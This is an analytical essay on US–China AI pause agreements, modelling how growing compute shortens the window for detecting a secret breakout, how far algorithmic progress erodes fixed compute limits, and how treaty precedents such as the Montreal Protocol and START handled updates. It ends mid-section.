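In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together. The group describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan. The two governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, those systems work on how to make stronger ones safe.

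A five-year pause can last only if each country still has time to respond when the other secretly breaks it. Li Gan tests this with a model in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months, less than a third of the way through the five years. That figure depends on illustrative numbers, but the same mechanism would affect any pause in which countries keep adding AI chips.

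### Why a six-month lead can give twelve months

Gan divides a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, which is what the follower copies from the leader. Once the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes.

Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month through diffusion. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month. If it was *G*₀ at the start, then after *t* months it is

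**G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ**

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which gives the catch-up time:

**T\* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a**

The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower has been keeping pace six months behind, so it advances by about 16.7 units a month. If 3.4 of those units come from its own research (*u* = 3.4) and 13.3 from diffusion (δ = 0.133), the formula gives about 12 months. After six months, when a follower moving at its old speed would have closed the gap, 31 units remain and the follower is gaining only 7.5 a month.

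A six-month lead therefore gives twelve months before the follower catches up only if most of the follower's progress comes from copying. Copying would have to supply 94% of that progress for a four-month lead to give a year, and 58% for an eight-month lead. A follower that copied nothing and kept a constant research speed would catch up in as many months as it was behind.

Nobody has measured how much Chinese companies depend on copying. Gan worked backwards from two of the AI Futures Project's own estimates in *How to pace the US frontier*, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. The model therefore shows how a six-month lead could take twelve months to close, but it is not independent evidence that the American lead would take that long. If Chinese companies depend less on copying than the estimates imply, the United States has less time.

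In the main example, twelve months is also the longest the leader could pause alone without letting the follower overtake it. A joint pause can last longer. In Gan's simulations, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% with a 12-month joint pause and 7% with a 24-month one. These figures assume that the first country to reach expert-level AI can end the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79%.

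### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Under the agreement, both countries stop trying to improve their models and stop adopting each other's methods, so the gap between them stays the same, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause can do research twice as fast as one that started on the first day, and one that starts two years in can do it four times as fast.

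| Months into the pause | Time a secret follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

In two years, the catch-up time falls by about half rather than three-quarters, because extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not its copying.

Inspections that are fast enough when an agreement begins can later become too slow, even if the inspections don't change. Suppose inspectors need ten months to find a breakout. If it began on the first day of the agreement, they would find it two months before the follower could overtake the leader. If it began at month 12, the follower would overtake the leader more than a month before they found it. Officials who compared only the two countries' best models would see no change over those first 12 months.

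### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan then asks whether each government would want to keep the agreement. Gan assumes that a country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and that it expects half of that control unless one side breaks out. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if only one does and 40% if neither does. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

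| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other keeps waiting | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing its AI, whether or not the other pauses. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1.0, although both would have preferred a mutual pause.

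Monitoring changes this by giving the other side a chance to respond. Suppose inspectors find a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, at random moments. The chance that they find it within a response window of *w* months is

**1 − e^(−mw)**

If they do, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because racing is worth more than waiting, which yields only 0.6. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

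**2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))**

Rearranged, this requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan writes this number as ξ, and it measures how tempting a breakout is. The monitoring needed to deter one is therefore

**m ≥ ξ/w**

When the window is 12 months, a detection rate of 0.032 a month is enough to deter cheating. Inspectors would have only a 32% chance of finding a breakout in time, but the potential loss from being caught would cancel out the expected gain.

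Each unit of *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Monitoring within this limit can be strong enough only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

By month 18, a country that pays for enough monitoring to deter a breakout is left with a value of 1.04, barely more than it would get from racing. By month 24, it would be left with only 0.70. Inspectors could still deter a breakout then, but both governments would refuse to pay for the monitoring.

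The 32% figure also means that a determined cheater would succeed more than two-thirds of the time. That is acceptable only if leaders weigh gains and losses as they do in the model. A government that wanted to keep the cheater's chance of success below 10% would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times the most either side would accept. A cautious government could therefore reject an agreement that passes this test.

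### What would make the agreement last longer or end sooner

The table changes one part of the main example at a time. The planned pause is 36 months long in every case.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Response takes one month to carry out | 14.8 |
| Response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
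| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Equal rivals, 12 months of progress decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, 6 months of progress decisive | never starts |
| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, the length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. A follower that breaks out after that does not have enough time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

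Each month that a government needs to restart its programme shortens the agreement by about four months. Idle research teams and half-dismantled training systems would slow a restart and so shorten the agreement. A country could protect itself by keeping a programme ready to resume, but its rival might see those preparations as the start of a breakout.

Agreements are harder between closely matched countries. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such an agreement could not start at the original cost, but it could at half that cost, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

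If two countries are equally capable, a cheater is ahead from the first day, so catch-up time no longer measures anything useful. Gan asks instead how long a secret programme needs to build a decisive lead. If that takes Δ months at the start of the pause, then *d* months into the pause it takes

**(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)e^(−γd)]**

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed. A breakout that needs 12 months at the start needs 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two. This is faster than the decline in the main example because equal rivals have nothing to copy from each other, so the secret programme depends entirely on research that gets faster as compute grows.

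An agreement can also last longer if it makes cooperation more valuable. In the main example, the follower does less effective safety research than the leader. If the agreement required both to do the same safety work, and inspectors could confirm it, the simulated risk at the end of a 36-month pause would fall by about a third. Gan applies that cut to the 10% risk in the game, lowering it to 6.8% and raising the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating a little less tempting and monitoring a little more worthwhile, which together reduce the critical window from 6.89 to 5.44 months. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety work raises monitoring costs by no more than 27%.

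Inspectors may find it hard to separate safety research from capability research, because much research improves both. In its plans for American regulation, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results. A company that used its safety research allowance to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) raises the more basic problem that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research gives.

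### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The window shrinks because compute grows, but when it becomes too short depends on the values assigned to survival, control and monitoring. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and that the monitoring cost is also illustrative. The speed of AI progress has little effect. If it took 36 months instead of 18 to go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses every human scientist, the agreement would last until month 19.1 instead of 18.9.

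The result is much more sensitive to how dangerous governments think a race would be. The game uses a 40% chance of catastrophe, but the simulations give 80%. If leaders believed the higher figure, they would rather keep waiting than restart development, and a rival that knew this could break out of the agreement without fear of a response. Safety research during the pause would slowly make a race more survivable, so the threat to restart would become credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement would then hold only until month 10.4. If leaders believed that full-speed development carried a risk of only 25%, they would gain so little from pausing that the agreement would fail almost at once.

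Being overtaken may also matter less than the game assumes. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits for the full 36 months. The follower passes the paused leader, but then has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The breakout is a disaster for the leader only if the follower can do something decisive with its temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's data centres. If what matters is reaching the most advanced level first, a breakout would gain this follower nothing decisive, and the leader's main worry would be what it loses by waiting.

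In the game, every finding is true. If inspectors wrongly reported a breakout in 1% of months, for example, governments that restarted development at every alarm would have a 17% chance of ending the pause by mistake within 19 months and a 45% chance within five years. They could check each finding first, but a month of checking would shorten the agreement by about four months, the same as any other month's delay in responding.

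The prospect of renewal could have the opposite effect. The game covers a single round of decisions, so a cheater gives up only the benefits of that round. Suppose each country also expects a further benefit of 0.5 from renewing the agreement later, and loses it by cheating or refusing to join. Complying is then worth 3.0, ξ falls from 0.383 to 0.095, and the critical window falls from 6.89 months to 1.3 months. In this example, the expectation of future cooperation helps more than cutting the cost of inspections in half would. Plan A has a planned end date, though, and the expectation would weaken as that date approached.

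### Whether Plan A could last five years

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains why the plan does not propose a longer pause. Agreements between rivals tend to break down, and hidden projects slowly make progress. Better chips and methods may also eventually let someone train a dangerous model on university equipment, and no inspection system could then cover every possible site.

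To verify a pause, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down those already in use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to sites that the other side could inspect. It expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop, and says that without this preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily.

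The group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at a rapidly increasing rate.

Gan's equations give a similar answer under simple assumptions. A hidden project with 1.5% of the leading country's chips, all used for research, would start at about 17% of the leader's research speed if the leader used half of its chips for research. If the project's chip stock never grew and it copied nothing, it would need about 15 years to make the progress that a leader at full speed makes in 18 months. Copying could shorten this a great deal, and Plan A would make copying easier by requiring companies to publish their research.

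The chips that inspectors know about pose the greater danger. A government could expel the inspectors or deceive their equipment and then use its entire declared stock, which would grow throughout the agreement. The AI Futures Project calls this stock "dry tinder".

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that an intelligence explosion taking a year at the start of the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under the plan, total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

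Most of that growth would come before the pause begins. From 2034 to 2040, compute would double only every one to three years, much more slowly than in Gan's example. If the formula for equal rivals used this slower growth and everything else stayed the same, the agreement would hold for 22 to 60 months instead of 12.4. At the slowest growth rate, it could last the full five years.

But this calculation assumes that a breakout would take 12 months when the pause starts. If compute had already grown a hundredfold by then, even the square-root rule would shorten the breakout to less than two months, well below the 6.89 months that the agreement needs. The initial stock of compute may therefore matter more than its growth during the pause. Gan's example also starts when AI has just automated coding, whereas Plan A would pause only after AI had reached the level of top human experts, so the 18.9-month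 limit does not directly apply to Plan A.

Equal rivals are the better comparison for Plan A because the plan would bring the United States and China closer together. Forethought points out that China would nearly catch up in compute and gain access to published American methods. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, compared with 80% and 8% before the agreement. The smaller gap might help persuade China to sign, but it would also leave the United States less time to respond if the agreement failed.

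The plan addresses the "dry tinder" problem through mutually assured compute destruction, in which a country that broke the agreement would lose its compute before it could benefit. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of a Chinese attack, and American chips would stop working unless China regularly sent them coded permission to continue. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement.

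Forethought doubts that enforcement could work fast enough. If an intelligence explosion takes a week, inspectors who need several days to detect it may be too late. The cheater could have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance, sent troops to defend its data centres, or copied its new models elsewhere before an attack.

A government might also choose not to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly replace the American data centres, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy. Joining the race might look better than attacking, especially to a new leader who had never been convinced that AI was so dangerous.

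Threatening to restart development in response to cheating works best when leaders think a race would be bad but survivable, while threatening to destroy everyone's compute is believable only if they think a race would be worse than losing their data centres. A five-year pause would have to remain credible as new leaders came to power and new evidence changed their view of the danger.

As one fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation without human approval. This would remove the delay and hesitation, but a single false finding of a violation could then destroy much of the world economy. Governments would also have to give machines a decision much like the one to use nuclear weapons, which they have promised to leave to people.

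In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that such an agreement would need no trust. He argues that each country would have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the people who settle disputes. Monitoring can detect violations, in his view, but it can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change.

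Gan's model addresses part of this objection because it includes each country's reasons for staying in the agreement, but it holds those reasons fixed while the window shrinks. Its monitoring cost also covers only money and effort, not the military secrets that inspections might reveal. Including those secrets would raise the cost, and the agreement in the main example cannot start if the cost doubles.

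Other proposals would limit the growth of compute instead. In Gan's model, the time left for a pause stops shrinking if compute stops growing, since a secret programme then gains nothing by waiting. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new chip factories and data centres while companies slowly improve their software. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but removing chips that people already depended on would be very hard. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant estimated that tight limits on compute could often gain 15 to 30 years without an attempt to stop progress in methods.

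An agreed pause would depend on keeping better methods away from hidden projects, since an algorithm, unlike a data centre, can be leaked. Forethought suggests improving security, favouring methods that work only on very large systems, and designing chips and software so closely together that the software would run badly on anyone else's chips. The AI Futures Project preferred growth in compute partly because more compute lets researchers build larger models whose written reasoning people can still read. With less compute, developers might turn sooner to smaller models that reason in a form people can't read.

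## Keeping agreed limits up to date as AI methods improve

Most proposed AI agreements would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Such a limit becomes less effective as methods improve, because developers can get the same result with fewer operations. Every country could obey the limit while legal models became as capable as the ones the negotiators had wanted to prevent.

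A detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require inspectors to approve and monitor runs above 10^22.

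If methods become *r* times as efficient each year, a result that takes *C* operations today will, after *t* years, take

**C ÷ r^t**

If training efficiency triples every year, a result that took 10^24 operations will take about 1.1 × 10^23 two years later. After a little over four years it will take less than 10^22, few enough that a developer could train the model without telling anyone. The draft's ban starts slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025. One year of tripling would bring the computation needed for an equally capable model down to the level where the ban starts.

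### How fast methods improve

Scher and colleagues take their threefold rate from a 2024 study of language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. The low estimates are 2.1, from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and 1.57 for very small training runs, from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). The table applies each rate to a result that takes 10^24 operations today.

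| Estimate | Yearly gain | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 2.3 × 10^23 | 6 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 10^22 | 2 years |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.8 × 10^20 | 13 months |

The 60-fold figure describes how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls once some model has reached it, which is what matters for a fixed limit. But the figure comes from drawing a line through the models that used the least compute at each level, and Epoch AI warns that such lines are often based on only a few models. Epoch AI's guess is higher than most because it includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, which most other estimates largely miss.

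Researchers also disagree about whether the gain depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods to see which changes saved computation. Most of the changes they tested helped little, and together these saved less than a factor of ten. The large savings came from two changes that help more in bigger runs. The more important was the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of text the model learns from. Together the two explain 88% of the gains that the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. A modern Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolate that even an early Transformer would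 have saved a factor of about 350 at the scale of notable models in 2023.

If this is right, a limit on computation also slows the improvement of methods. Developers who can't do larger runs can't get the larger savings, and they may overlook a method that looks unimpressive in a small test. A hidden project with few chips would gain less than the headline rates suggest.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used no more than about 10^18 operations, so the conclusions about large runs are extrapolated from far smaller ones. Better data may also matter more than better designs. When Patel and Han combined model designs and collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, the newest text gave a 12-fold saving and the newest design a 3.7-fold saving. These savings appeared in runs of 10^19 operations, far below any proposed limit, and Patel and Han suspect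 that careful selection of text matters less for large models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated 4- to 8-fold gains a year but had too little data to test whether they depend on scale. Nobody has measured the rate near 10^24 operations, where the draft would set its limit.

### What a training limit leaves out

A model can also become more capable after training if it does more computation each time someone uses it, as reasoning models do when they work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to such models brought about the same gain as a tenfold increase in initial training, at a much higher cost per answer. The number of operations used in training is therefore a less reliable measure of what a model can do. The capacity to run models this way is also growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that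 capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

The draft would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance research towards superintelligence. That assumption is out of date, since AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, as METR found. An agreement signed now would therefore also have to control what the best models work on.

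Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes a limit on computation per training run less effective, because the new model benefits from the computation behind the stronger one but only its own run counts toward the limit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges that distillation probably reduces the computation needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but not tenfold. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that copies made without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

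Spreading a training run over several sites does not reduce the number of operations, but it makes the run harder for inspectors to find by looking for a large data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a government set on cheating could easily afford the extra cost, even if it were 30%, so inspectors would have to watch many smaller clusters as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses restricting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and relying on intelligence agencies. Each of these responses reaches further into ordinary computing or depends more on spying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade if distributed training techniques keep improving.

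If efficiency tripled each year for two years, a further threefold saving from copying and a tenfold gain from reasoning would together reduce the operations needed from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^21, below the level at which the draft requires monitoring. This probably overstates the reduction, because improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes, they got a 7.9-fold saving, whereas multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7-fold.

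### How the 2025 draft would work

The draft has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and governments cannot recall the ones that people have downloaded. For any run above 10^22, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree before training began.

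Other proposals are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a ban, with thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, that thousandfold difference equals about six years of progress.

Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would monitor these sites continuously, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Growth in compute shortens a pause, and the two leading governments could slow that growth by capping chip production.

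Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unregistered cluster of that size is too slow to be much use for a banned run. But if AI methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could match the result of the 10^24 run in 81 days. To preserve the original delay, the agreement would have to require registration of any cluster with more than one chip.

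The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help people train models outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips and their manufacture. Applied work, such as in medicine, would remain unrestricted. A technical body would decide which restricted research could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

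The same body would test newly trained models to see what a given amount of computation could achieve, and propose new limits. If waiting posed a security risk, its director-general could immediately change the compute limits, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

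This is fast enough, because methods that improve threefold each year improve by less than 10% in 30 days. The weakness is that a single veto can restore the old limit on day 31.

### What limits on research would cost

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but support them because governments can't keep lowering a compute limit forever. If AI methods improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 operations within four years, which 16 H100 chips can perform in nine days. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would have to fall to 10^20 in the same period, which the same chips can perform in less than two hours. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt would be feasible and consider morally undesirable.

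Slower research would give inspectors more time. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would stay above the monitoring level for 11 years instead of four. But the draft is for a halt that might last decades. Even a 1.5-fold yearly gain compounds to more than 3,000-fold over 20 years, so the restrictions would have to stop almost all progress.

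Enforcing limits on research would require governments to supervise researchers closely. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from other countries, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Each country would have to punish forbidden research severely enough to deter it. The draft cites American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent, but the US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law can restrict what private citizens discover for themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the monitoring for repression, though they consider an uncontrolled race a greater danger to freedom.

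By one estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough to watch, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret programme but could miss a few researchers with ordinary computers. Counting people also misses research that AI systems do themselves.

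How much of this intrusion is justified depends on how fast methods improve, which is disputed. At the rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, methods would improve about 41-fold during a five-year pause, and a result that takes 10^24 operations today would still require a training run large enough to be monitored at the end. Tighter compute limits might then be enough without a general ban on research, but they would not be enough if methods improved threefold each year. A narrower ban on methods that defeat inspection would affect fewer people and protect the part of the agreement that is hardest to replace, although companies also have ordinary reasons to use some of these methods, such as training models across several sites.

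### Changing the rules without a new treaty

Formal amendment is usually too slow for this. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and its members have never amended it.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a quicker way to tighten limits. Members can speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment", which binds every member without ratification. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing and most of the developed countries voting. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

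Members of the Montreal Protocol used both adjustment and amendment at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustment replaced a plan to halve the use of certain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) with a plan to end it by 2000, and it took effect after about eight months. The amendment, which covered more chemicals, took effect after 25 months. In 1992 another adjustment moved the CFC deadline from 2000 to 1996. If AI methods improved threefold each year, they would improve about twofold in eight months and tenfold in 25 months.

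The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simpler procedure for technical changes, but it can still be slow. After someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, several governments proposed in October to add such agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the proposal.

START, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, is closer to an AI agreement between two rivals. It set up a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the two sides could settle disputes, improve inspection procedures and work out how the treaty applied to new kinds of weapon. They could make technical changes without ratifying the treaty again, as long as the changes did not alter anyone's basic rights or obligations. The commission could act quickly when both governments agreed, but either could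 block a decision. New START had a similar commission. Russia called off one of that commission's meetings in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

The Montreal Protocol's majority vote would not help an agreement controlled jointly by the United States and China, since neither could outvote the other. They could instead agree in advance on a default that applies when they disagree. For example, the compute limit could fall by two-thirds every year unless both governments voted to keep it, so a country that wanted a weak limit could not get one by blocking every decision.

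An automatic schedule can be wrong, however. If methods improved only 2.1-fold a year, a limit that fell by two-thirds each year would be about four times stricter after four years than the negotiators intended. The two governments could use the technical body's tests to correct the rate, but both would have to accept the results. A schedule also can't extend a training limit to cover the computation used to run a model after training. That would be a new obligation, like adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol.

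### Whether concealment or detection improves first

AI can help a government disguise purchases, design smaller facilities and do without specialists who might reveal the programme. It can also help inspectors search satellite images, trade records and sensor data. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled this contest for secret nuclear weapons programmes, with starting scores of 50 for detection and 20 for concealment. Their concealment score rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, driven by commercial technology, while the detection score rises in steps when governments introduce new tools.

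They compared two small detection upgrades, in years 3 and 7, with three large ones, in years 1, 3 and 6. The large upgrades also made detection more sensitive to the gap between the scores. The assumed 5% chance of a secret attempt each year gives an average of half an attempt per decade. The table shows how many attempts would escape detection on average.

| Concealment doubles every | Small, later upgrades | Large, early upgrades |
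|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Early investment almost eliminates the risk when concealment improves slowly but barely helps when it improves fast. In the equations, concealment with a doubling time of seven months overtakes detection after about 13 months. The large upgrade in year 1 delays this only until month 17, and detection never catches up despite the later upgrades. Allison and Herzog find that when concealment improves rapidly, introducing an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling its size.

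The scores are illustrative, and the assumption that only concealment improves smoothly works in the cheater's favour. The result is also sensitive to evidence that technology can't hide. The model gives inspectors at least a 10% chance of finding any programme, and raising this minimum to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenario. Protection for whistleblowers, which the 2025 draft includes, might therefore help as much as a new sensor.

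The model does not cover AI agreements, but its assumption about timing fits them fairly well. A cheater can adopt a new method of concealment as soon as it works, while inspectors can use a new tool only after both governments have tested and accepted it. The 2025 draft repeats an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip monitoring that can resist a capable state.

Inspectors still gain a lasting advantage from introducing tools early. If they record a chip's sale and location when it leaves the factory, better concealment later can't erase the record, and the owner has to explain where the chip went. If they start two years later, they first have to find the chips that nobody recorded.

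## How quickly governments and companies can decide

A state must decide to act before it can use a new inspection tool, tighten a limit or answer a breakout, and decision times vary widely. The United States and the Soviet Union spent six years negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. From January 2027, New York will give AI companies 72 hours to report a serious incident. The table compares such times with growth in the length of software tasks that AI can finish, assuming that this length keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

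| Process | Time | Growth in AI task length |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, start of talks to signature (1981–1987) | 6 years | about a million-fold |
| New START, start of talks to signature (2009–2010) | 11 months | 8-fold |
| New START, signature to entry into force (2010–2011) | 10 months | 7-fold |
| Proposed wait before a new AI model helps build the next | 60–90 days | 1.5- to 1.8-fold |
| California's deadline for reporting serious AI incidents | 15 days | 10% |
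| Cuban missile crisis (1962) | 13 days | 9% |
| New York's deadline for reporting serious AI incidents | 72 hours | 2% |

Such a trend is unlikely to last six years, so the first figure is not a forecast. But negotiators who listed dangerous AI capabilities at the start of six-year talks could not expect the list to still make sense at the end.

Disagreement, rather than drafting, took up most of the years of INF negotiations. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, as new American missiles arrived in West Germany, and the two sides did not meet again until March 1985. In February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped insisting the treaty be tied to limits on American missile defence. The negotiators then finished the text, with its detailed inspection rules, in a little over nine months.

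New START went faster because its negotiators could build on the 1991 START treaty, which was due to expire on 5 December 2009. They still missed that date by four months, and the US Senate did not approve the new treaty until late December 2010. For 14 months, neither the United States nor Russia had a treaty right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces. This did little harm because those forces changed slowly. In AI, a 12-month breakout could begin and end within a gap that long.

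A draft agreed by experts in advance could save governments several months once they want a deal. It would do less to shorten the years before they want one. Even in the 1970s, the SALT negotiators were too slow to stop multiple-warhead missiles.

### Thirteen days in 1962

Governments move much faster in an emergency. Soviet medium-range missiles reached Cuba in early September 1962. An American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October, analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October. He announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October.

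The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis came after a detection delay of about five weeks. American officials caused part of that delay by keeping U-2 spy planes away from western Cuba for more than a month, because they feared that Soviet air defences would shoot one down.

Kennedy used the first six days of the Cuban missile crisis to change his mind and choose a blockade. On 16 October he and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike, perhaps followed by an invasion, without knowing that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons. The advisers who wanted a strike pressed for speed because they hoped to hit the missiles before crews could fire them. By 28 October the Central Intelligence Agency thought that all 24 medium-range launchers were ready. The blockade gave Kennedy more time because it stopped further deliveries and put pressure on Khrushchev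 whether or not the missiles already in Cuba were operational.

He could also deliberate in secret. For six days the Soviet government did not know what he had found, and American newspapers that had pieced together part of the story held it back at his request. A government that discovered a rival's secret AI programme might have less time to decide, particularly if the evidence came from companies or commercial satellites.

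### What a reporting deadline covers

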